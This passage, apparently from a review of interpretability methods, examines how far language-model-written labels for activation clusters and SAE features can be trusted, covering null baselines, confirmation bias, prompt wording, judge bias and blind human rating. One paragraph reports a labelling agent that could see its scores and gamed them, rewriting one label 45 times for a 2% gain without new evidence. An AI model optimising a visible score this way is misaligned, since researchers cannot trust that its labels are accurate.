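The human annotators found 26 of the 269 clusters uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues report that ChatGPT successfully labelled 21 of these, and they credit its proficiency in processing large amounts of text. They show three examples, labelled "Motorsport Terminology", "US State Abbreviations" and "Education-related terms".

Some of these are probably real successes. An annotator may not recognise a list of state abbreviations or racing terms, and anyone can check the label once it is given. But a labeller that names whatever it receives would also have a high success rate on clusters with no common property, if raters accept loose names.

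This is hard to rule out because of how the raters worked. QCRI's *NeuroX Projects*, a list of the institute's annotation tasks, includes a separate task for the uninterpretable clusters, in which people judged whether ChatGPT's labels were correct. The figure of 21 presumably comes from this task. Unlike the original annotators, who had to find a pattern themselves, the new raters only had to check whether a proposed pattern fitted, and this kind of test mostly produces confirmations.

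The number 26 also differs from an earlier count. Dalvi and colleagues had found 36 meaningless clusters among 279, which left 243 meaningful ones. Subtracting 26 from the later study's 269 clusters also leaves 243, so the ten clusters missing from that study all seem to be ones that people could not name. If ChatGPT had failed on all ten, its record would be 21 of 36.

ChatGPT occasionally abstained. Its share of uninterpretable clusters was 3.3%, or about nine, though some of these may be clusters that the content filter blocked, which would not reflect ChatGPT's judgement. It also occasionally reported finding no clear label without being invited to. Two of the 17 adjective clusters in the further-trained BERT are labelled "Adjectives with no clear label" and "Adjectives with no clear category or theme".

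The filter blocked requests to label clusters about crime and assault. It also prevented Mousi and colleagues from getting a label for a cluster of racial slurs in a model that detects hate speech. Listing each word only once helped somewhat, but anyone who uses labels to look for bias may still find them missing for the clusters that matter most.

Two steps would show whether the 21 names are discoveries or inventions:

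1. Draw random words from the same corpus and make lists that match the 26 clusters in length and in how often words repeat. Give these to the labeller with the same prompt, mixed in with the real clusters. The share that it names without reservation is its rate of naming nothing.
2. Hold back half of each cluster's words when asking for the label. Give new raters the label and a mixture of the held-back words and words from neighbouring clusters, and ask them to pick out the members. Do the same for the random lists.

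Raters given a label for a random list should do no better than guessing. If they do clearly better with ChatGPT's labels for the 21 clusters, the original annotators missed something; otherwise, the labels only sounded right. Because people sometimes see patterns in random text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did, a fair trial would also measure how often people find patterns in the random lists.

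Mousi and colleagues also printed classifier accuracies beside ChatGPT's labels, but these don't measure whether the labels are correct. They trained the classifiers to recognise a cluster's words from their activations, without using the wording of the label. The classifier for "Names of people and places in the Middle East" has an accuracy of 0.97, and would have scored the same whatever ChatGPT had called the cluster. A control task, which measures how much a classifier can achieve by memorising, reached 0.90 for the same cluster.

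The wording of the labels did matter in a further experiment, which used them to group clusters under broader headings. Mousi and colleagues grouped 17 clusters of adverbs this way, ranked the neurons associated with each cluster, and compared them with the neurons for adverbs in general. On average, 36% of the top ten neurons were the same. If a label had described an adverb cluster's topic instead of its part of speech, the cluster would have been left out without anyone noticing.

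### Other labellers and more evidence

In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI compared labellers on features of an SAE for GPT-2. Language models of different sizes labelled 350 features, and one researcher labelled 35. A scorer then used each label to pick out the passages in which the feature was active. Labels from larger models scored better, and the models' labels resembled the human ones. The human sample was small, and EleutherAI cautions that people don't always write labels with such scores in mind, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a person would find the label poor.

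The choice of labeller thus makes a difference, though in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment the draw of examples mattered more.

Label scores hardly changed in EleutherAI's experiments when the researchers added the strength of each activation, asked the labeller to reason step by step, or listed the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next. The labellers tended to overanalyse the examples and focus on irrelevant details, which led to vague labels. EleutherAI suggests that this may be because the labeller was too small or ran in compressed form, so a stronger model might make better use of the same material.

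The extra evidence could completely change the label for an individual feature. One feature, in a model called Pythia, was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The labeller, Llama 3 70B, listed these and reported no interesting pattern in the preceding words. It was then given the words that the feature promotes, including "her", "she" and "herself", and revised its label to mention female pronouns. EleutherAI describes the feature as promoting gendered pronouns. A labeller given only the active passages would have written something about function words, which would have been a fair description of those passages.

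Llama's comment on the preceding words is also a small example of a labeller reporting no pattern. Its prompt included the qualifier "if there are any" in the instruction to look for patterns, but ChatGPT's prompt for the BERT clusters did not.

### Stronger models and permission to decline

Labelling prompts now often contain more than a word list. For *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), Mistral-Small-24B labelled each cluster from up to 20 of its most frequent tokens, four sentence contexts and the ten most frequent next-token predictions. This information would probably have been enough to recognise the cricket scores. The researchers treat the labels as "hypotheses for inspection" and do not use them in the clustering or its evaluation, although some of their later summaries depend on them.

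It is harder to say whether newer labellers favour meaning over form less strongly. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* compared language models' labels with human ones for 500 clusters of program code. The first human annotators were computer-science students with experience of Java. The researchers concluded that the language models' labels were often more consistent and "semantically expressive". Consistency is weak evidence that labels are right, since a labeller can repeat the same mistake. A labeller that favours meaning over form would be expected to produce expressive labels, as with the verb cluster, whose label was more expressive than "third-person verbs".

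Showing the labeller some non-members addresses the problem more directly. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet texts from near the centre of a cluster, along with texts from neighbouring clusters, and had it write a title, a description, and rules for what belongs and what doesn't. Given all 64 labels, a language model then assigned unseen texts to the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing, so the labels clearly carried a good deal of information. The errors may come from poor labels or overlapping clusters, and the overall accuracy doesn't show which.

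The researchers behind *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) also used contrasting examples for SAE features. They asked for the concept present in passages where the feature was active and absent from passages where it was silent. This wording assumes that there is such a concept, so the labeller has to propose one. The decision to reject it comes later. A language model applies the label to new passages, half of them active, and the researchers drop the feature if the label's F1 score is below a threshold. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of accepted passages that are really active, with recall $R$, the share of active passages that the label catches:

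$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The threshold has to be fairly high for this to work. A label so vague that it fits every passage has a recall of 1 and, with equal numbers of active and silent passages, a precision of 0.5. Its F1 is 0.67, although its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing. Any threshold below 0.67 would accept a label like "Actions/Events in News Articles".

A researcher can also let the labeller decline. *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses a separate prompt to sort concepts into semantic, syntactic, mixed and unclear. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* gives Claude Opus 4.5 the names and categories of the 25 products that activate a neuron most, and explicitly lets it answer "No clear concept". But the prompt asks for a broad label and permits this answer only "if you cannot find a stable broad theme at all". Most lists of 25 products have some broad theme, especially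 when the labeller can read the shop's categories, so even a strong model has little reason to decline under this wording.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that invented names are less of a worry because the language model labels structure that clustering has already found and "does not fabricate concepts from nothing". This is fairly convincing for the paper's own clusters, because they consist of tags already written in ordinary words. Activations are not written in words, so that reason for trusting the names doesn't apply to clusters of them.

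If the labeller could decline more freely, it might also decline to name clusters that are merely difficult. The state abbreviations that BERT's human annotators could not name would then have stayed unnamed. A researcher could run the same labeller with and without the option to decline, on real clusters and random lists, and count the names it invents and the real patterns it declines to name.

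## How confirmation bias enters

Once a cluster has a label, the person checking it may be tempted to look only for examples that fit. Psychologists have studied this habit since at least 1960, when Peter Wason published his 2-4-6 experiment. The experiment helps explain why reading more examples doesn't always make a label more reliable. Researchers have recently run it on language models.

### Wason's task and positive testing

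Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. An experimenter told them whether each one followed the rule. People tended to guess something like "even numbers increasing by two" and then to try triples such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so the experimenter always said yes to these triples, which gave people no reason to drop their wrong guess.

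*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Only six participants announced the correct rule at their first attempt, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it. The ratio was 0.24 among the people whose first announcement was wrong.

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing examples you expect to fit is not a fault in itself. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out the argument case by case. Let $H$ be everything that fits the hypothesis and $R$ everything that fits the true rule. An example $x$ refutes the hypothesis in two cases:

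$$x \in H \text{ and } x \notin R, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \notin H \text{ and } x \in R$$

A positive test picks an $x$ inside $H$, so it can only produce the first kind of refutation. In Wason's task the guess was too narrow. All of $H$ lay inside $R$, so no positive test could refute it. When a hypothesis is too broad, only a positive test can refute it. If $H$ and $R$ partly overlap, either kind of test can refute the hypothesis.

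For a label, $H$ is everything the label fits and $R$ is the cluster. Unlike Wason's participants, people who check labels usually draw their examples from $R$, by taking another member of the cluster and asking whether the label fits it. This check can reveal a label that is too narrow. For example, a few more names from ChatGPT's cluster of "Surnames with 'Mc' prefix" would soon include one that doesn't begin with "Mc".

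Checking a cluster's members can't reveal that its label is too broad. ChatGPT labelled BERT's cluster of third-person present-tense verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", and a hundred more verbs from the cluster would have fitted that label about as well as the first ones did. Verbs such as "won" expose the mistake because they fit the label but lie outside the cluster. To find them, a researcher has to collect words that fit the label and check whether they belong to the cluster. Klayman and Ha call this a positive test, and it would have helped here.

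### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's task for eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This made eleven set-ups, and they ran 80 games with each. Each game began with three whole numbers that fitted the hidden rule and three other rules. The model then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple for 45 rounds.

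All eleven set-ups ran more tests that agreed with their guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and the share of games solved ranged from 6% to 73%. Set-ups with higher ratios generally solved more games.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One told the model to choose a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other told it to look for two complementary rules at once. They report that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but in their results table these averages match only the six set-ups with a thinking mode. In the five without one, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

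Testing habits explain only part of the difference between models. Qwen3-32B solved 41% of its games with thinking mode on and 33% with it off, even though turning it on lowered the model's ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests from 0.50 to 0.14.

Bertolazzi and colleagues' games are closer to labelling because the hidden rules concern the meanings of words. In one game, the model saw a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and had to work out that the rule was "animals". The three items came from a narrower category, vertebrates, so first guesses were usually too narrow and only a negative test could correct them. Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game.

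Success rates ranged from 12% to 75%. Models tuned to follow instructions without extended reasoning used between 66% and 82% of their tests on examples that fitted their guess (positive tests), and none solved more than 41% of the games. GPT-5.2-Chat, the most successful model, used 27% of its tests this way. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. The games were designed to require negative tests, so this result doesn't mean that negative tests are better in general.

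Some failures had another cause. In nearly all the games it lost, GLM-5 had at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as a shared first letter, although every rule in the benchmark was about meaning. ChatGPT made the opposite mistake with BERT's clusters by overlooking shared spelling.

These results apply most directly to agents that choose their own tests. A labeller that gets one prompt and returns one label doesn't choose tests. The researchers choose its examples and judge its answer, so any bias has to come from the prompt, the judge, the readers or the researchers' selection of results.

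### A prompt that gives away the subject

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tries to list the kinds of steps that reasoning models take. The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences from the reasoning these models wrote while answering exam questions, and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained very small SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 features and at most three active per sentence. With so few features, an SAE works much like a clustering algorithm, and they treat each feature as a category of sentences.

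For each category, OpenAI's o4-mini read the 100 sentences that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random ones from the same category, then wrote a title and a description. It was told that the sentences came from a language model's reasoning and asked for "the precise cognitive function" they served. A labeller with these instructions is unlikely to describe a group as sentences about physics, even if that is what they have in common.

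The labelling prompt determines what kind of name each group of sentences gets. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the labelling brings in no assumptions about which mechanisms exist, because the SAE has already found the categories, but this is right only about which sentences are grouped together.

The researchers also had a person name the 15 categories of one model from the sentences alone. This annotator tended to describe the subject matter, writing "Calculate physical properties", for example, where o4-mini had written "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues conclude that o4-mini captured the higher-level mechanism, but it may have written about mechanisms because the prompt asked for them. Giving o4-mini the same sentences with a neutral prompt would help to decide between these explanations.

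*Beyond Linear Concepts* gives the labeller even more information in its naming prompt, including the network's name, the layer and the source of the text. For clusters in roughly the last third of the layers, the prompt also includes an instruction to give heavy weight to the network's next-token predictions, which it describes as closely connected to that layer. If these clusters get names that sound like predictions, the instruction may be the reason.

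Mousi and colleagues showed with narrower prompts that wording matters. Telling the model what a study is about may have a further effect, but this is only an argument, because neither of these two papers reports labelling the same clusters without that information.

### One model family as author and judge

Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge labels written by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Models from one company may share training data and habits of phrasing, so GPT-4.1-mini may rate o4-mini's descriptions as precise even when they are not.

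The researchers compared their judges with human annotators. On the three tasks used to grade labels, agreement was between 0.45 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.80 or more on well-defined categories. These figures don't show whether the judges grade o4-mini's labels more leniently than labels from another source.

A project by Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, addresses that question more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote labels for SAE features, and scored these and labels by human experts in the same way. The table gives the averages for 27 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. "Delphi" is EleutherAI's labelling software, which produces a label in one pass.

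| Author of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

The human labels did much worse on detection and fuzzing, in which a language model applies the label, and only slightly worse on the embedding score. A language model that favours labels in its own style would produce this pattern. But the human labels were also more complicated. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think such qualifications make the scorer less accurate.

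So the evidence for a family effect is suggestive at best. To measure it, researchers could have models from two families label the same clusters, then have a model from each family judge both sets of labels. If each judge gave its own family's labels higher marks than the other judge did, the shared family would be the likely cause.

### Seeing the label before the examples

A reader who has just seen the title "Stating Intermediate Results" will probably look for intermediate results in each sentence that follows. This may have made ChatGPT's names for the BERT clusters that people could not name seem to fit better, but the ratings don't show by how much.

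Venhoff and colleagues' human annotator wrote titles for the 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's. Eight of the human titles matched o4-mini's exactly, six matched partly and one disagreed. In the main text, the researchers count the partial matches and report that 14 of 15 categories matched a human-written label. That is generous, because in some of the partial matches the person described the content and o4-mini described a mental operation, and the taxonomy depends on that distinction.

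They also count the one real disagreement in o4-mini's favour, arguing that its title better reflects the function relevant to their work. They may be right, but if agreement and disagreement are both taken as support for the labels, the comparison can hardly provide evidence against them.

Blind naming protects a check against this bias but doesn't show how strong the bias is. To measure that, a second group of people would need to judge the same labels with the examples beside them. Researchers could then count how often this group accepts a label that blind annotators would not have written.

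### Picking the labels that tell a story

A study with hundreds of labels is likely to contain some that fit almost any theory. If researchers report only the ten most telling labels, readers can't know whether those are typical and may be misled even if every label is accurate.

Venhoff and colleagues guard against it by selecting a taxonomy for each of nine reasoning models by score instead of by hand, and by listing each selected taxonomy in full. For every model, they tried six layers and ten numbers of categories, and had o4-mini write five sets of titles for each combination, which makes 2,700 sets of labels in all. Since the scores depend on the titles and descriptions, the labels influenced which layer and how many categories the study used. The best-scoring taxonomy from such a large search will also tend to score higher than it would in a fresh test (see the section on null baselines).

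The total score is the average of three parts, which catch different mistakes:

- **Completeness** is the judge's rating of how well a sentence fits the category it belongs to. It covers only members, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. "Actions/Events in News Articles" would probably do well on it.
- **Consistency** is the F1 score of a judge that sorts members from non-members, so it can catch a broad label. However, the judge's instructions say to ignore the topic of a sentence and to accept one that serves "the same underlying purpose", which favours labels about functions.
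- **Independence** is the share of category pairs that a judge finds sufficiently different after reading their titles and descriptions.

Venhoff and colleagues originally planned to measure independence from the SAE itself, by comparing the directions of its categories. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The values were consistently near 1, so the measure couldn't help to choose between SAEs, and the researchers compared the wording of the labels instead. Two categories with almost the same direction can still get quite different descriptions, and the new score would count them as independent. The high similarities may have a harmless cause, such as a large component that all the sentences share, but comparing label texts can't establish that.

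A test of whether the categories are stable is also hard to interpret. When the researchers retrained one SAE with five random seeds, 93.3% of its features had a match in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But if features within one run are already very similar, many wrong pairings could pass the same threshold. The similarity of unmatched features would show how demanding the test was.

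The paper's main experiment depends much less on the names. The researchers used the categories to steer an ordinary language model towards the behaviour of a reasoning model, and the procedure would give the same results if the categories had numbers instead of titles. Replacing the right category with a random one made the steering much less effective, so the categories differ in their effects. But this doesn't show that a category called "Metacognitive Self-Prompts" involves anything metacognitive. We know how large the search was, but we can only argue about how much selection influenced the resulting picture of reasoning.

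### Non-members, blind labels and fixed predictions

Some labelling prompts include non-members to prevent labels that are too broad. Venhoff and colleagues asked o4-mini to state what each category excludes but gave it examples only from inside the category, so it had to infer the exclusions without any non-members for comparison.

Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an SAE feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". When a language model wrote sentences about music videos, the feature did not activate on them. These non-members suggested that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

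Blind labelling means withholding any information the task doesn't require. A labeller can name a cluster without knowing what the study hopes to find, and a judge can rate a label without knowing who wrote it. *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses this method to sort clusters into types. The sorting model is given tokens, contexts and predicted next tokens, but not the clusters' names, the network, the corpus or the layer. The paper finds that clusters reflecting both the current text and the predicted next token become more common towards the end of the network. The instruction about late layers can't have caused this, because it appeared only in the naming prompt.

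A blind prompt can still be biased by its wording. The sorting prompt describes the predicted tokens as "auxiliary evidence". Among 20,894 clusters from two networks, none received the type for clusters best explained by those predictions alone. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 SAE features by hand and judged that seven were about the network's output but had labels that missed this. Clusters and SAE features may differ in this respect, but a count of zero is reason to suspect the prompt's wording.

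Researchers can also fix their predictions in advance. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' games, a player had to state its current guess before each test, so the researchers could see afterwards whether the test could have refuted that guess. Someone checking a cluster label could write down which texts should belong and which should not, and only then check which texts are in the cluster. Otherwise they could easily stretch the label to fit a surprising result, for example by deciding that "sports terms" was always meant to include the names of stadiums. To prevent selective reporting, they could also decide beforehand how many labels to read and how to choose the ones that appear in the paper.

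### Agents that try to break their own labels

A labeller can also test its own label on the network. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system for SAE features in which GPT-5 plays several roles:

1. It reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. The prompt requires at least one to be a negative control, which describes text that should not activate the feature.
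2. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
3. The system runs the text through the network and measures the activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another text. At the end, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label.

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, had labelled one feature as responding to negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature. SAGE's final label describes the ending of "can't". Texts that fitted the old label but didn't activate the feature showed that the label was too broad, in the same way as the label for the verb cluster.

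Han and colleagues compared the generative and predictive accuracy of SAGE and Neuronpedia's method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three networks. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a label that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its strongest known example. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the label. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

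The larger gain was in generative accuracy, which favours narrow labels. It tests only texts that fit the label, so a label that covers a small part of what activates a feature can still score perfectly. The gain was modest in predictive accuracy, which also penalises a label for what it leaves out. SAGE's main tests resemble generative accuracy because they check whether a text that fits the hypothesis activates the feature. They work well for narrowing labels that are too broad. To discover that a label is too narrow, SAGE depends on its rival hypotheses and on negative controls, which its review step may request.

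Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a wider range of tests. It could write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differed only in the supposed cause, and texts designed to show that its current label was wrong. It still averaged slightly lower over the three scores than Delphi, which does not test its labels (81.6% against 83.8%). The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 of the 27 features, and the human experts had the best label for the remaining one.

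The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", and the agent found that it responds to nouns connected with television. But the agent could see its scores as it worked, and it often tried to raise them instead of making its labels more accurate. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rewrote the label 45 times for a 2% improvement, without gathering any new evidence. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both.

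These two studies conflict less than they appear to. SAGE's large gain was in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't measure, and neither agent gained much on predictive measures. The agents also used different language models, and GPT-5 may be better at designing tests than Claude Haiku 4.5. Either way, an agent that tries to refute its labels will still drift towards labels that do well on the final score.

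Cost is another obstacle. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, whereas the price Paulo and colleagues gave for bulk labelling works out at $0.0002 per feature. For now, such agents are more practical for the few labels that a conclusion depends on than for a whole catalogue.

### Keeping labels out of the measurements

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026) shows how a study can cluster activations without using its labels. At each layer, it compresses the activations of 100,000 tokens to 50 dimensions and applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned. HDBSCAN assigned a median of about 45% of tokens to clusters. Because it can leave tokens out, the labeller has fewer arbitrary groups to name than it would with k-means or Ward's method.

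To compare the clusters of two layers or networks, $P$ and $Q$, the paper looks at every pair among $N$ tokens:

$$\text{CBA}(P,Q)=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\,s_P(i,j)-s_Q(i,j)\,\bigr|$$

Here $s_P(i,j)$ is the similarity between the cluster memberships of tokens $i$ and $j$ in $P$, and $s_Q(i,j)$ is the same for $Q$. The score is 1 if $P$ and $Q$ group the tokens the same way. No label appears in the formula, so the score would be the same even if every label were wrong. The paper's findings about which layers and networks resemble each other therefore can't come from a labeller's preferences.

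Two of its summaries do depend on a language model's judgement. One reports that clusters based purely on grammar or word form give way to mixed ones in later layers. The other divides the clusters shared by English and Mandarin sentences into semantic and syntactic types. If the language model tends to label clusters as semantic when their members share only form, as ChatGPT did with BERT's clusters, both summaries will be inaccurate.

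The names also affect how the researchers interpret one of their comparisons. An algorithm matched clusters between two training stages of the same network without using their names. The researchers then read the names of the matched pairs and found the pairs at layer 15 less coherent than those at layer 14. One pair was "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols". They suggest that training changed the concepts there. The fall in the CBA score between the two layers supports some kind of change, but mismatched names could also mean that one name is wrong. Comparing the clusters' tokens directly would avoid that doubt.

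## Checking labels against human judgement

When a study's conclusions depend on its labels, researchers usually ask people to check them. How useful this check is depends on the task. Researchers can show people a label and ask whether it fits, ask them to name the cluster without seeing a label, or show them several labels and ask how well each one fits.

### Approving, naming and choosing

Asking raters to approve a label is the weakest check. Seeing the label leads them to look for what it describes in the examples, and a vague label is easier to approve than a precise one. A high approval rate is also hard to interpret, because the task usually includes no labels known to be wrong, which would show how often the same raters approve a bad one.

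*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* reports that a single expert, who could see GPT-4o's labels for the 500 hand-labelled clusters, judged 95.8% of them acceptable when the model was given a carefully developed prompt. The expert also preferred GPT-4o's syntactic labels to the human ones in 38.4% of cases and its semantic tags in 83.2%. The comparison wasn't blind, because the questionnaire identified GPT-4o's labels. Its instructions for the tags were that at least three should be "really good and better", which may favour a labeller that writes a long list. Because there was only one rater, the results can't separate the quality of the labels from the expert's leniency.

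People who name a cluster without seeing the model's label can't be influenced by it, and they can report that there is nothing to name. If their name matches the model's, the match is fairly good evidence that the label describes something visible in the examples. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Two correct names can differ in breadth, as "rock bands" and "American rock bands" do, and someone has to decide whether they count as a match. People may also fail to name a coherent cluster because they don't know enough about its subject.

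Researchers can ask raters to choose a cluster's label from a set that includes labels written for other clusters. If raters don't know who wrote each label, the marks they give the wrong ones show how lenient they are. The test is harder when the wrong labels come from sibling clusters, because almost any sensible label will beat one from an unrelated cluster. Even then, the label raters choose may be a poor description that is only better than the others.

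### Spotting the intruder

Some of the stricter designs go back to research on topic models, statistical methods that find groups of related words, or topics, in a collection of documents. People who used these models typically assumed that the topics were meaningful. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested the assumption in large user studies. One of their tasks was word intrusion, which Mayhew (2013) sets out in lecture slides on the paper:

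1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person to pick out the one that doesn't belong.

In an invented example, a person has to find the intruder in "goalkeeper, penalty, sonata, striker, referee, offside". A random guess is right one time in six. The intruder, "sonata", is common in another topic, so it doesn't stand out merely by being rare. The task has a right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a phrase sounds good.

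Topic models are usually scored automatically by how well they predict documents they haven't seen. Chang and colleagues also found that models with better scores could have less meaningful topics.

Word intrusion tests the group of words without a label. A researcher could adapt it to test a label by showing the label to half of the raters and taking the intruder from a sibling cluster. For BERT's cluster of percentages, the intruder could be a sum of money. If the raters who see the label find the intruder no more often than those who don't, the label adds little to what the examples already show.

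In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave annotators another task with a right answer, which was to work out a language model's prediction from visualisations of its concepts. The annotators were right 78% of the time with concepts from the researchers' own method and 54% with concepts from clustering. Labels could be tested the same way, by asking a reader to guess the model's prediction from the label of the relevant cluster. The researcher would have to hide the original text, since anyone who reads a film review can guess the model's prediction without a label.

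### What agreement among raters can show

If several people judge the same labels, researchers often report Fleiss' kappa. Its formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_j p_j^2$$

$P$ is the share of pairs of raters who give the same verdict on an item, averaged over all items. $p_j$ is the share of all verdicts that fall into category $j$. $P_e$ is how often two raters would agree if both chose verdicts at random in those proportions.

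Suppose three raters judge 200 labels. All three accept 150 and reject 5, and on each of the remaining 45, two accept and one rejects. Pairs of raters then agree 85% of the time. But 90% of all verdicts are "acceptable", so chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa is $0.03/0.18$, or about 0.17. If the verdicts had been evenly divided, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

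In this example 50 labels received at least one rejection, but the raters agreed on only five of them. The result shows that most labels passed but gives little idea of which ones are bad. The raters may not be at fault, since kappa tends to be low when nearly all the labels really are acceptable. Kappa should therefore be reported with the number of verdicts in each category. The ratings of ChatGPT's labels for BERT clusters were nearly as lopsided, with 91% accepted, but their kappa of 0.71 means that the raters largely rejected the same labels.

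Kappa measures only whether the raters agree with one another, so a high kappa doesn't make a label true. Raters who see the same examples and follow the same instructions can all make the same mistake, such as accepting a label that is too broad because they see only members of the cluster. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, for example, the two annotators often agreed that sentences from random directions in BERT had a pattern.

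A kappa also applies only to the question that the raters answered. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* reports kappas of 0.577 and 0.525 for three raters. They judged whether a piece of code, or the cluster it belonged to, helped to explain why a network assigned a program to a particular programming language. Neither kappa applies to the labels, 95.8% of which the single expert accepted.

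### The Atlas study

Guide Labs, an AI company, used both unaided naming and blind choice to test the labels in Atlas, the concept library from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The clusters in Atlas consist of tags that a language model gave to passages of text, not of activations. Before naming the clusters, the company dropped about 17,000 of the 80,000 because the language model had rated their tags too incoherent. Both facts should make these clusters easier to name than clusters of BERT's activations.

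In the first phase, nine annotators saw only a list of words for each concept. These were the words with the highest lift in the passages that carried the concept, excluding very rare ones. The company sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the library's nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. The annotators named each list and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the words formed a recognisable concept.

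Annotators gave 303 responses, typically three per list, with a mean rating of 3.52. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses, were undecided in 27%, and found the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. They agreed unanimously on whether a list was coherent for only 53% of the concepts. If they had been asked to approve a suggested name instead, they could easily have missed the incoherent lists, because each would have come with a fluent name.

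In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several candidate names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, again from 1 to 5. The candidates were the model's label, two names that people had written in the first phase, and two distractors taken from the labels of other concepts. If a concept had no second human name, a deliberately generic filler took its place. The candidates appeared in random order, the annotators didn't know who had written which name, and nobody rated their own.

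| Candidate name | Mean rating | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human name | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor: concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor: neighbour in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The model's labels received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the human names. The low marks for the distractors show that the annotators weren't approving anything plausible. Even so, the distractors' score of 2.72 is close to the middle of the scale, which is high for labels that belong to a different concept.

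The comparison between the model and people favoured the model. People had to find a name from the word list alone, while the model wrote its labels from 50 to 100 of a cluster's tags, which are already short descriptions of the text. Some concepts also came from technical fields that the annotators may not have known. The ratings are good evidence that people find the model's labels suitable, but they don't show that a model names the same material better than people do.

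It is also unclear how Guide Labs narrowed the original 100 concepts to 34, since the paper's Appendix D explains only how the 100 were sampled. The smaller set did include concepts whose word lists had low coherence ratings. For these, the model's names led the human names by only 0.22 points, compared with more than 0.5 for the others. The ratings are also unevenly spread. All eight annotators scored 20 of the concepts, which accounts for 160 of the 205 rounds of scoring and leaves about three rounds for each of the other 14.

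Guide Labs was testing its own labels, although blind rating limits how much its hopes could bias the scores. The paper acknowledges that the study doesn't validate every concept individually. It also treats the result as support for using a language model to judge, at scale, whether words match a concept's name. Justifying that use would require comparing the language model's judgements with people's on the same task, which the blind ratings didn't do. On a different task, rating whether tags and concepts fitted a passage, people's scores correlated with the language model's but were about 0.4 points higher.

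### Automatic scores and human scores

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, made such a comparison for SAE features by adapting word intrusion. Each question has five short passages. Four activate the feature and have their active tokens marked. The other activates different features but not this one, and has randomly chosen tokens marked. The task is to find this passage, and random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

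Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, on 105 features of SAEs for the small model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the active passages came from the top tenth of activation strengths. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. They then calculated how closely four automatic scores followed the human scores across features.

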